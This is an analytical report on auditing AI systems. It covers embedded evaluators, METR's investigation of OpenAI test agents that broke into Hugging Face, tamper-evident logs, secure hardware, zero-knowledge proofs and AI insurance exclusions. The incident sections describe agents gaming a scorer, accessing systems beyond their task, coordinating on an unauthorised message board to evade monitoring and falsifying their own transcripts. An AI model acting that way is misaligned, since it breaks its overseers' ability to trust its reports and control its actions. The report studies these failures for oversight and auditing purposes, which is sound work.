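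The details of the attack support Apollo's position. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to put into production. A test before public release would therefore never have included that model. OpenAI has also said that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training as early as May.

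The other 5 per cent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release. METR had published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of that model on 26 June, about two weeks before the attack. This doesn't mean that METR did poor work, because OpenAI had switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards for the July tests, and a pre-release evaluation was unlikely to recreate tens of thousands of agents running side by side and able to reach each other.

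It is less clear that embedded evaluators would have prevented the attack. They might have made the same mistake as OpenAI's own employees, who had at least as much access as any outsider would get. After an outage on 4 July, the employees investigated the agents' activity and replaced the affected system, which erased the messages on it. They restarted the tests on 7 July, and within about a day the new agents had found ways to communicate again.

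Apollo's best answer is that outsiders bring different skills. It concedes in its earlier argument for outside assessment that developers know far more about their own training runs than a third party can learn. But detecting a model that schemes against its developer takes skills that building a product doesn't, and an outside group can develop them by working with several companies. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it would get some of that work. The advantage it describes also depends on more than one developer granting access.

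Apollo Research (2026) also argued in May that deeper access is more urgent if a model can recognise tests. A deceptive model could then behave well until release, so evaluators need methods for looking inside it. Records of ordinary use inside the company would also help, because the model is less likely to treat that work as a test.

### Claims that evidence can refute

An assessor with an employee's access could look at almost anything, so somebody has to decide what to look for. In its principles of 30 September, Apollo proposed that embedded evaluators assess specific claims and report the results publicly. This would break the developer's argument that a model is safe into statements that evidence can support or contradict.

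Apollo is using this design at OpenAI. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the four claims it will assess, which concern "subversion", or models covertly working against their developer's intentions:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer.
- Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
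- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The claims need different evidence. To assess the claim about incentives, Apollo can look at the training data and what the training rewarded. The claim about internal use depends on monitoring records. A single clear case would refute it, but confirming it is much harder, because an assessor who reads 10,000 clean transcripts still can't rule out an attempt in the next one or in activity that nobody logged. A careful assessor would therefore report how much of the activity they could see and how likely their search was to find an attempt.

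This design makes it harder for a company to redefine safety after seeing the results. But like a summary, it can leave things out, because the assessor could confirm all four statements without examining a problem that none of them covers. METR's more open-ended search at OpenAI could fill some of that gap. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), METR may decide what to investigate as it looks for dangerous or unexpected behaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed. A separate assessment will check whether OpenAI's systems can recognise such behaviour. The two approaches work well together because an open search can find new problems, while a fixed claim lets readers see whether the company has solved an old one.

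### METR's proposals for companies and incidents

METR also wants assessors to look beyond individual models. Early in 2026 it assessed risks from AI agents inside several companies. METR (2026) told its supporters that broad analysis and deep access had let it set an upper bound on the risk without the caveats of its earlier projects. For the risk that models pursue the wrong goals, it considers repeated assessments of a whole company much more promising than a new assessment of each model at release. Assessors would then schedule their work around the company's use of AI, including models that are never released to the public.

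The access still had limits. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that the assessors set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. They also left out some unflattering claims that they could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main question. They stand by their conclusions but want future assessments to have clearer standards for what a company must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

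In July 2026 METR proposed a way to investigate incidents, which The Decoder describes as having two parts. Investigators would first establish facts such as which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents tried to deceive people or worked together. They would also ask whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances. Then they would look for the cause, asking whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour and whether the company's planned remedy would deal with it.

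Investigators would read transcripts, interview employees and study the conditions of training, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so a shorter inquiry might publish the basic facts first. One such inquiry began at OpenAI almost immediately.

### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research planned to spend two days at the company, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they spent six days there in all. METR took no payment for the work.

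Wijk and colleagues received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought, along with 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents used. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say they have disclosed any redaction that mattered to their conclusions.

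An incident log might have recorded the attack as one break-in, though it involved about 700 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. None of these figures explains why the agents did it or how they worked together.

The agents were looking for ways to fool an automated scorer, not for the answers to the test, which they had already found a way to work out. Their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained by cheating, and that they hoped Hugging Face's systems would contain clues about how it worked. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra compares them to students who steal an answer key and then hunt for the surveillance footage that could expose them.

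The agents were wrong about the scorer. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI wasn't using one that read transcripts, so the agents could have received full marks for the answers they had. The investigators also learned that many of the tasks, 30 to 40 per cent by the test designers' estimate, were impossible to solve in the permitted way, which pushed agents towards cheating.

A company that concluded the agents attacked to steal answers might just hide the answers better. That would do little about agents that try to deceive whoever checks their work, which is a more serious problem for anyone who relies on monitoring. The evidence that these agents meant to deceive is fairly strong because it includes what they did as well as what they wrote. They kept working for days after they had the answers.

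The transcripts also showed that the agents coordinated closely. One agent handed out work to hundreds of others and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Once the attack was under way, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board joined in, although their reasoning showed that they recognised it as outside their task and unethical. A safety engineer who saw the 700 violations only as separate incidents might try to make each agent more obedient but leave open the channel that connected them.

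In an interview, one researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in some situations, which might also explain why they accepted requests from strangers on the board. The agreed scope did not include investigating this, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to fix the problem. The inquiry answered many of the factual questions in METR's July proposal but left the role of training largely unexamined. This is a good argument for longer investigations, though OpenAI deserves some credit for letting outsiders in while its own inquiry was still going on.

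The investigators could also check whether they had the right records. Their first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the break-in, which could easily have missed agents that used the board but didn't attack anyone. On the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had, chosen because the agents had used the board. They then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them. From this they estimated that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board, though many had small pieces missing.

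Raw records can be false as well as incomplete. In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, an agent had made part of the record differ from what happened. The cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious experiments, but they can't rule out subtler ones. Auditors can't safely assume that a transcript is a perfect record of an agent's actions, because these agents were trying to falsify theirs.

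### When there is too much to read

The main objection to direct access is that nobody can read all 1,300 transcripts. Many ran to several million tokens, the small units of text that models process. Even if each had only 1 million tokens, or about 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for one transcript and 65,000 hours for all of them, which is more than 30 years of full-time work.

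Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents. They used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could by hand but often had to accept the agents' conclusions. They found errors that had gone unnoticed for some time and expect that others remain. They think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes and written more useful reports.

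Another problem was that the reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may have been too charitable or made the agents seem more impressive than they were. They noticed no lies in its analysis but aren't confident they would have caught any. A model from another developer would have avoided the most obvious conflict of interest, though different models can make the same errors.

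Wijk and colleagues still relied on OpenAI's model for their summary, which a sceptic could fairly criticise. But unlike someone who receives only a finished count from a company, they could change the question, run the analysis again and open the original transcript when a result looked odd. They did this over three visits, and each return visit led to substantial revisions of their report.

The objection is stronger for some findings than for others. Anyone with the records can confirm that agents exchanged messages about fooling the scorer. The number of messages depends on how software sorted 1.2 million entries, but an error of a few thousand would hardly change the conclusion. Judgements about how well the agents cooperated, or how deceptive they intended to be, deserve less confidence because they rely much more on which passages the reading agents selected.

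Other forms of access could show an auditor even less of the original material than this one did. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise material too sensitive for a company to share directly. If the auditor can't check any of those summaries against the originals, they have most of the weaknesses of a company's own report, even if the auditor chose the questions. Letting the auditor inspect a few randomly chosen originals on the company's premises would restore some of the benefit of direct access.

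The burden is also much smaller for an ordinary deployment. At two minutes each, one person could read the retailer's 3,000 flagged conversations in 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. Reading the full million would take about 17 years, so an auditor would have to sample the rest or have an AI model read them. Sampling is good for finding common problems but can easily miss rare ones. If 100 of the 997,000 unflagged conversations contained serious failures, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about nine times in ten.

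An AI reader could search every conversation, and the auditor could check a random sample of its findings by hand and publish the error rate. If 10 of 200 sampled findings were wrong, an insurer would know roughly how far to trust the rest. The auditor would also need to read some conversations in which the AI reader found nothing, to look for problems it missed.

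## The case for provable summaries: checking a number without seeing the records

Reading transcripts helps an auditor only if the transcripts are genuine. Wijk and colleagues found some that agents had falsified, and a company could falsify its own. Suppose the retailer's monitor flagged 3,250 conversations in March, and an employee edited 250 of them to look harmless before the auditor arrived. The auditor might count only 3,000 flagged conversations even after reading every record the retailer holds.

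In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) distinguish how much an auditor sees from whether anyone could have altered it. An auditor with full access to editable records still has weak evidence. If they are right, the dispute between aggregates and raw evidence is partly misplaced. An insurer might do better with one unforgeable number than with a large set of transcripts that the retailer could falsify.

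### Fixing the records with a hash tree

A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes a set of records, so that anyone can detect later changes. The retailer could make one in four steps:

1. When a conversation ends, software combines the transcript, the monitor's label (flagged or not) and a long random number. It runs them through a hash function, which turns any file into a fingerprint of, typically, 32 bytes. Changing one comma changes the fingerprint completely. The random number prevents outsiders from guessing a transcript and confirming the guess.
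2. The software joins the fingerprints in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results. After 20 rounds, a million fingerprints have shrunk to one, called the root.
3. The retailer sends the root to an outside witness, such as the insurer, who stores it with the date.
4. If an auditor later asks for a conversation, the retailer supplies the record, its random number and the 20 neighbouring fingerprints needed to recompute the root. A match with the witness's copy shows that the record hasn't changed.

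Without a witness, the retailer could edit some records, rebuild the tree and present the new root as the old one. It could also show the insurer one root and the regulator another. Ghanem and Al-Bander take the arrangement from certificate transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites.

The root proves that the records existed in this form when the witness received it, but not that they were true. A retailer can edit a record before committing to it, and committing every hour rather than every month cuts the time it has to do so from up to a month to at most an hour. The verifier must also trust the witness not to help with a forgery. The root alone doesn't prove the count either, so somebody still has to open the records or prove the total in another way.

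Ghanem and Al-Bander don't measure how much computation this takes, though they say the work of checking grows in proportion to the number of records. At 10 kilobytes a conversation, the month's records come to 10 gigabytes, which an ordinary computer can hash in minutes.

Model providers could make it harder to invent records before the commitment. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, reports that Anthropic and Google already sign parts of their models' reasoning cryptographically. If a customer sends the reasoning back, the provider can tell whether anyone has changed it. These signatures aren't designed for outsiders to check, but if an insurer could check signatures on whole replies, the retailer would struggle to pass off a reply the model never wrote as genuine.

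### Opening records at random

Once the witness has the root, an auditor can test the records cheaply by choosing some at random and making the retailer open them. If a share *d* of the records is false, each opening has a chance of 1 − *d* of landing on a genuine one. The chance that *k* openings catch at least one false record is therefore:

1 − (1 − *d*)^*k*

| False records in a million | Share *d* | Openings *k* | Chance of catching at least one |
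|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 300 | about 95% |
| 250 | 0.025% | 300 | about 7% |
| 250 | 0.025% | 12,000 | about 95% |

As a rule of thumb, an auditor needs about 3/*d* openings for a 95 per cent chance of finding an edited conversation. Small frauds therefore take many openings to find, even when they matter. The 250 edited conversations are one in 4,000 of the total but nearly 8 per cent of the true flags. The auditor can't narrow the search to the 3,000 flagged conversations, because the edited ones are among the other 997,000.

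Repeating the check every month improves the odds. If the retailer hid 250 flags each month and the auditor opened 300 records each month, the auditor would have about a 59 per cent chance of catching at least one hidden flag within a year. That could deter a retailer that would lose its insurance if caught.

The formula also assumes that the auditor can recognise a false record on opening it. This is easy if somebody edited the record after the commitment, because the fingerprint no longer matches. If the retailer committed to a genuine transcript with a false label, the auditor can run the monitor again and compare the labels. One mismatch isn't proof of fraud, because an AI monitor may label a borderline conversation differently the second time. But if somebody rewrote the transcript before the commitment, both checks will pass, and the auditor would need a copy of the original from the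 model provider or the customer.

Opening 12,000 records also exposes 12,000 conversations to a stranger. The next two methods can check the total without opening any.

### Counting inside secure hardware

*AI Identity* (2026) describes the trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that outsiders cannot read the data inside or change the program while it runs. The hardware also supports attestation, which lets a verifier remotely check a signed statement of which program is running.

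The retailer and the insurer would first agree on a counting program and record its fingerprint. The retailer would load the program into the secure hardware, and the insurer would check the hardware's attestation against the agreed fingerprint and the chip maker's public key. The program would then read the million records, rebuild the hash tree and stop if the root differed from the witness's copy. Otherwise, it would run the monitor on every transcript, count the flags and sign the total together with the root. The insurer would receive the total, 3,000, and the signatures without seeing any conversations.

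This proves that the agreed program got 3,000 from the committed records, but the insurer still has to trust the hardware. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) warn in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* that a bug in the chip's built-in code could break both the secrecy and the correctness of the result. A side-channel attack, which infers secrets from physical traces such as timing, could do the same.

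The insurer also has to trust the program, because attestation identifies software without showing that it works. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a package of AI safeguards that shipped with most of its rules not loaded and no warning of the fault. Attestation alone would not have caught this. The retailer's insurer should therefore ask for a fingerprint of the rules actually loaded, as well as the monitor's name and version.

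Secure hardware seems to slow models modestly. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite earlier studies in which image-recognition models took 1.05 to 2.13 times as long in secure hardware as outside it. Those studies used an older generation of chips, so they are only a rough guide to how much a language model would slow down today.

Availability is a bigger obstacle. Ansari found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock offers attested use of a model through its ordinary interface. Google and Amazon rent out secure hardware, and Nvidia builds it into some AI chips, so Ansari expects attested models within two or three years. The retailer could already count its flags on rented secure hardware if its monitor is small enough to run there. If the monitor runs on a vendor's ordinary servers, the attestation doesn't cover it.

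### An AI auditor behind a filter

Some questions require judgement, which a counting program can't provide. An insurer might want to know, for example, whether the retailer's staff really investigate flagged conversations. To answer such questions, Rowstron (2026) proposes in *Agentic Witnessing* to put an AI auditor inside the secure hardware.

The company first hashes all its files, and the auditor stops if a file later doesn't match its hash. The verifier sends questions, the auditor looks through the files, and a filter lets out only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits of information, so a limit of 40 questions caps the leak at 80 bits. That is far too little to copy a transcript, but a single bit can reveal that a particular customer complained. Protecting individuals against well-chosen questions requires other tools, such as differential privacy,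 which adds random noise to the answers.

Rowstron tried the system on the code behind 21 published computer science papers, asking five questions, including whether the code did what the paper described. Each audit took about 20 to 85 minutes. When he supplied a wrong paper at random, the system detected the mismatch every time. It also found that his own code didn't yet limit the number of questions, although a draft of his described such limits.

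The answers were less stable on matters of judgement. Three questions concerned only the code, such as whether it was complete, yet 18 of the 63 answers to them (29 per cent) changed when only the paper was different. Rowstron puts the share at under 20 per cent, which is correct only if the total includes answers to the two questions about the paper. He says the changed answers were mostly borderline and advises readers to look at the full verdict as well as the one-word summary.

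The trial provides little evidence about secrecy because Rowstron simulated the secure hardware, which his computer lacked, and the auditor sent what it read to a Google model running elsewhere. A dishonest company could also instruct the auditor to approve by planting text in its files. Rowstron doesn't claim to prevent this and relies instead on the signed log, which would preserve the planted text as evidence if a dispute reached court.

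The number of records would be another problem for the retailer. Rowstron suggests limits such as 50 file requests per question, so an auditor under that limit couldn't open all 3,000 flagged conversations one by one. It would have to search or sample them, and both methods have weaknesses.

### Proving the count in zero knowledge

A zero-knowledge proof would also keep the records hidden, but the insurer wouldn't have to rely on a chip maker. Scaramuzza and colleagues write the statement to be proved as *C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*. Here *C* is a calculation that the software has broken down into additions and multiplications, *x* is the input everyone can see, *w* is the input the prover keeps secret, and *y* is the result.

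For the retailer, *x* would be the root that the witness holds, *w* the million records and *y* the number 3,000. The statement would be "I hold records that produce this root, and the agreed monitor flags 3,000 of them." If the monitor flagged 3,250 of the records, the retailer would have no practical way to construct a valid proof of 3,000.

Generating such proofs is slow. In tests by Scaramuzza and colleagues, a simple model with 110 parameters took under 5 microseconds to run but about 0.6 seconds to prove, more than 100,000 times as long. Checking the proof took about 0.15 seconds. At 0.6 seconds each, one computer would need about a week to prove a million results, which is feasible for a monthly report.

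But a 110-parameter model is too small to read a conversation. The largest model tested, an image classifier with 3.5 million parameters, took just under 8 seconds per proof, or about 90 days for a million proofs. A model one-eighth the size took equally long because the software padded all the models to the same length, so these times don't suggest that larger models would be as quick. Even a small language model, with 8 billion parameters, is more than 2,000 times the size of that classifier. According to Ansari, no major vendor offers zero-knowledge proofs of a model's output, and the method needs roughly 5 to 10 more years of research before it works for the largest models.

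Sampling can reduce computing time here too. In one test by Scaramuzza and colleagues, the software proved only about one result in a thousand and linked the rest with hashes. The average time per result for the 110-parameter model fell from 594 milliseconds to about 1.5. They call this a saving of four orders of magnitude, but their figures give a factor of about 400. The measurement is also unreliable, because each run had only 300 inputs and would usually have included no proof. As with random opening, the unsampled results carry a much weaker guarantee.

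The retailer could instead prove an easier statement, that 3,000 of the committed records carry the label "flagged". The proof would then involve hashing and adding but no AI model. It would not show that the labels were right, so an auditor could open a random sample of the records to check them.

Scaramuzza and colleagues say that, for either statement, the method shifts trust rather than removing it. The verifier has to trust the mathematics, the software that builds the proof and the way that software ties the proof to the right records and model. The proof covers a version of the model whose numbers are slightly rounded, and the rounding could change the label of a conversation close to the threshold.

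A harder problem is that the retailer could prove claims about one monitor and use another in daily operation. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap and cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which software behaved differently during tests, as a warning. Attestation of the running service could close the gap, but the verifier would then have to trust the hardware after all. A zero-knowledge proof is therefore most useful when the records are already fixed and the question is only about them.

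### Four grades of evidence

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence from 0 to 3 by the strongest tampering it survives, as part of a wider model of auditor independence. The table applies these grades to the records behind the retailer's 3,000 flags.

| Grade | Source of the records | Tampering that becomes detectable | Tampering that could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account of what it did | None | Any, including by the agent |
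| 1 | Ordinary logs kept by the retailer or model provider | The agent changes its own history | The company that keeps the logs rewrites them |
| 2 | Signed logs in a hash tree with an outside witness | A company rewrites the logs after committing to them | A company invents records before committing to them |
| 3 | Records produced in attested hardware or with a proof of each model output | A company invents records before committing to them | Someone breaks the secure hardware itself |

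An audit gets the grade of the weakest record its conclusion depends on. An audit that relies on a flawless zero-knowledge proof about ordinary logs still gets grade 1, because the retailer could have edited the logs before building the proof.

Grade 3 may not always be worth its cost. Ghanem and Al-Bander examine four kinds of fault in an agent that checks invoices, including an employee who rewrites the log afterwards, and grade 2 is enough for all four. Grade 3 matters when the verifier suspects that the company invents records from the start. An insurer with no reason to suspect the retailer could reasonably accept grade 2 with hourly commitments, while a regulator investigating fraud would want more.

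Even grade 3 doesn't show that the customers were real. The retailer could have a program hold 500,000 routine conversations with its own agent. If none were flagged, the rate would fall from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, and every record would be authentic. The number of flags would stay the same, so it is harder to manipulate than the rate.

### Genuine records that cover too little

Ghanem and Al-Bander stress that a record can have integrity without coverage. A high grade shows that nobody could have altered the record unnoticed, but the record may still leave out most of what matters.

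Their evidence comes from Joel Hillier of Certisyn, a company that sells verification services, who applied their grades to his firm's own records. The firm had fingerprinted pages at 3,413 public web addresses, in 4,734 observations. It had to exclude 82 addresses because its software might have read only part of the page. At 74 of them, the software had stopped at its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. The fingerprints were correct, and a witness could have certified them, but they might have covered only the beginning of each page.

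Hillier also found 298 pages whose fingerprint had changed between observations. The length stayed the same in 294 of them, so comparing only lengths would have missed nearly every change.

These figures are for web pages and don't measure how often AI logs have such gaps, but the same fault could easily affect the retailer. Suppose its logging software keeps only the first 20 messages of each conversation. If the agent made a false promise in message 35, the monitor would never receive it, and a hash tree would preserve the truncated version.

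Ghanem and Al-Bander adopt Hillier's remedy, which is to attach a declaration of scope to every important record. The declaration has three parts, filled in here for the retailer:

- **Whether the observation finished.** The software saved 960,000 conversations in full and cut off 40,000 at message 20.
- **The population.** The records cover all customer service chats on the retailer's website in March.
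- **The exclusions, with reasons.** The retailer left out phone calls, because it doesn't transcribe them, and test chats by staff.

If a record has no declared scope, the auditor may draw conclusions only about the part somebody observed. Ghanem and Al-Bander also want the audit report to give the share of important records with a declared scope. They keep this share separate from the grade because someone can tamper with a complete record, and secure hardware can attest an incomplete one.

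The retailer writes the declaration itself, so it could lie about the scope as well as the count. But an auditor can test a definite statement of scope. If the declaration covers "all chats on the website in March", the auditor can compare it with the website's own traffic figures, which isn't possible with only a count of "3,000 flags".

### Twenty mechanisms and a hostile deployer

Ansari's survey covers 20 mechanisms, of which 6 monitor AI systems, 7 verify claims about them and 7 restrict what they do. Ansari describes 15 as "currently deployable", including usage records, output filters and limits on how fast a customer can send requests. Ansari expects two more, including attested hardware, within a few years. Zero-knowledge proofs and a certificate for each output need more research, and monitoring the energy used by each request is still speculative.

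"Currently deployable" means that at least one major provider runs the underlying technology, even if outsiders can't yet rely on the results. Reports of capability tests count as deployable, for example, though no vendor in the survey signs the results cryptographically. Most of the mechanisms that would let a sceptical outsider check a claim aren't ready.

Ansari then rates the 20 mechanisms against people who want to defeat them. The table shows how many were rated adequate against a hostile user, such as a customer trying to trick the retailer's agent, and against a hostile deployer, in this case the retailer.

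| Capability of the adversary | Adequate against a hostile user | Adequate against a hostile deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High (such as a state) | 3 | 0 |

Vendors built most of these tools to control users, and those tools work only if the deployer leaves them on. A capable deployer can run a model on its own computers, where the vendor's filters, meters and limits don't apply. Only attested hardware and the signing of tool calls and reasoning are still adequate against a deployer of medium capability. Both are cryptographic, which supports the case for provable summaries.

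The support is weaker than the table suggests. Ansari rated attested hardware as if vendors already offered it. The survey also rates it adequate against a medium-capability deployer but not against a low-capability one, even though a defence that stops a stronger opponent should stop a weaker one. A second person rated 7 of the 20 mechanisms for readiness and agreed with Ansari on 5. One of the two disagreements was about signing, which the second rater considered less ready. The general pattern that protection falls as deployers become more capable is more believable than any single rating.

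### Conversations that nobody logged

All these methods fail if a conversation never enters the log. Suppose the retailer sends its angriest customers to a second copy of the agent, which runs an openly available model on the retailer's own server and keeps no records. The hash tree would be intact, the auditor's random openings would all succeed, and the secure hardware would count correctly. The zero-knowledge proof would also be valid, because the monitor did flag 3,000 of the million logged conversations.

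A verifier can look for gaps by comparing the log with records that the retailer doesn't control. All four vendors in Ansari's survey meter usage for every request, so an insurer could compare the model provider's bill with the number of logged conversations. If the bill implied 1.2 million conversations, the retailer would have to explain the 200,000 missing from the log. The bill wouldn't include the second agent, though, because its model runs on the retailer's own server.

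Other records might reveal conversations missing from the hash tree. The bank that pays out refunds would have a record of any refund with no matching conversation. The retailer could also be required to give every customer a receipt proving that their conversation is in the tree, so that a complaint without a receipt would point to a gap. But suppose the second agent wrongly told a customer that her warranty had expired, and she paid for the repair herself without complaining. The bank would have no refund to match, and the insurer would never learn about the conversation.

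## How much a failure rate says about rare and correlated losses

Even a complete and accurate log may contain no example of the loss that would ruin an insurer. Suppose a customer asks the retailer's agent whether a heater with a frayed cord is safe to leave on overnight, the agent says yes, and the house burns down. The agent might give such an answer once in 10 million conversations or never, and a month of records isn't enough to tell which.

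Insurers cope with rare events by covering many unrelated customers. A few houses burn each year, and the premiums from the others pay for the damage. This method works badly for AI agents because many of them run on the same few models. A lawyer writing in the National Law Review points out that a chatbot's bad answer may reach thousands of customers, compared with one for an employee's bad email. A defect in the underlying model could reach the customers of thousands of companies in the same week.

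According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company. He worries instead about a failure in a widely used model that sets off thousands of claims at once, which he called "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

The strongest case for excluding AI losses is that an insurer can't measure how often an event happens if it hasn't happened yet, and can't spread a risk that hits all its customers at once. Any price it quoted would be a guess, and a bad guess could make it insolvent.

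### What the new exclusions remove

Insurers have covered AI losses for years without meaning to. Unless an exclusion applies, a general liability policy pays when a business injures someone or damages property, whether an employee or a chatbot caused the harm. Insurers call this silent coverage. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that over 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent in March 2026. The estimate must be rough, since insurers know little about how their clients use AI.

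American insurers now have standard wording to end it. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), owned by the data firm Verisk and unrelated to the body behind ISO 42001, writes policy forms that insurers across the country use. It published its generative AI exclusions in July 2025, for use from January 2026, and insurers can choose whether to attach them. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from an association of independent insurance agents, describes three versions. The last column applies them to the retailer.

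| Form | Harm it excludes when generative AI is involved | Claim the retailer could lose cover for |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | The house fire, or a false accusation against a competitor |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only, which includes defamation | The false accusation, but not the fire |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and finished work | An injury from a product sold with AI-written safety instructions |

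The table doesn't include the agent's more ordinary failure, a false promise about a warranty. A customer who only loses money has usually suffered none of the injuries listed, so the retailer would seek cover under a professional liability or technology policy instead. Insurers are adding AI exclusions to those policies too. A Hamilton Select professional liability form excludes claims "in any way involving" the policyholder's use of generative AI, according to a second article in the National Law Review. W.R. Berkley has a broader "absolute" exclusion for claims attributable to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone.

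Even the ISO forms may apply broadly, because a loss can "arise out of" generative AI without AI being the main cause. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* gives the example of a builder who uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply. But courts read ambiguous policy wording against the insurer, and the policyholder's lawyer could argue that a definition of AI broad enough to include predictive text is ambiguous.

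### How far the exclusions have spread

Insurers have adopted the wording quickly, at least in their filings. Trades Coverage, an insurance seller, found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in state filings up to 31 July 2026, compared with none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed the ISO forms or their own equivalents by April, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). The exclusions were still spreading through general and professional liability policies in November, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

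The 2,369 records are filings with state regulators, so the headline about "thousands of policies" is a misreading of the data. A filing only gives an insurer permission to use a form. One insurer filing one form in 40 states could presumably account for 40 records, and the form might appear on 100,000 policies or on none. AI Central reports that AIG told the Illinois regulator it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately. A lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes told Carrier Management (2026) that nobody may know how widely insurers use the forms until policies come up for renewal.

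Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that seven insurers accounted for over 60 per cent of the generative AI exclusions filed from January to late April. Regulators had approved over 41 per cent and refused less than 1 per cent. In July, Trout and colleagues gave an approval rate of over 80 per cent. The difference may be because many filings were still pending in April, but the two counts may also cover different forms.

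About 40 per cent of the exclusions in the Big “I” data were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a loss has used up the policy beneath them. Insurers that cover only very large losses are the most exposed to rare catastrophes, so this pattern fits the case for exclusion. It would be harder to explain if insurers mainly wanted to avoid small claims about chatbots.

Companies that lose silent coverage can't always buy it back. Trades Coverage found no separate policy on the regulated market that would restore the coverage contractors lose to the exclusions. By contrast, cyber insurance already existed when ISO began excluding cyber losses. Risk & Insurance's *Worried About AI Risk?* calls the market for policies that expressly cover AI "early and thin", and says demand is low because losses haven't appeared at scale.

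### From flags to harmful conversations

The case for exclusion is too pessimistic about the retailer's ordinary failures, because its agent makes enough small mistakes for an insurer to estimate how often they happen. But the monitor's count of 3,000 flags a month isn't that estimate, because some flags are false alarms and the monitor misses some harmful conversations.

Correcting the count requires two facts about the monitor. Sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it leaves alone. Suppose they are 80 per cent and 99.8 per cent. The flag rate is then 80 per cent of the harmful conversations plus 0.2 per cent of the harmless ones, and rearranging gives:

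true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For the retailer, it gives (0.003 + 0.998 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.998 − 1), or about 0.125 per cent, which is roughly 1,250 harmful conversations a month. The monitor catches about 1,000 of them, misses about 250 and raises about 2,000 false alarms.

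The estimate depends heavily on specificity.

| Specificity | False alarms a month | Harmful conversations flagged | Estimated harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | about 1,000 | about 2,000 | about 2,500 |
| 99.8% | about 2,000 | about 1,000 | about 1,250 |
| 99.7% | about 3,000 | 0 | 0 |

A difference of 0.2 percentage points can determine whether the same 3,000 flags mean 2,500 harmful conversations or none, even though all three monitors would seem excellent to a buyer. At 99.6 per cent, the formula gives a negative rate, so at least one input must be wrong.

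Measuring specificity that precisely with test conversations would be laborious, because estimating a false alarm rate of 0.2 per cent to within a tenth of its value would take about 190,000 conversations known to be harmless. Reading a sample of the flagged conversations is much easier. An auditor could read 300 of the 3,000 in ten hours, and finding 100 harmful ones among them would put the monthly total of correct flags between roughly 840 and 1,160. This small amount of raw evidence would remove the largest source of error in the aggregate, because the insurer would no longer need to know the specificity.

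### Finding what the monitor misses

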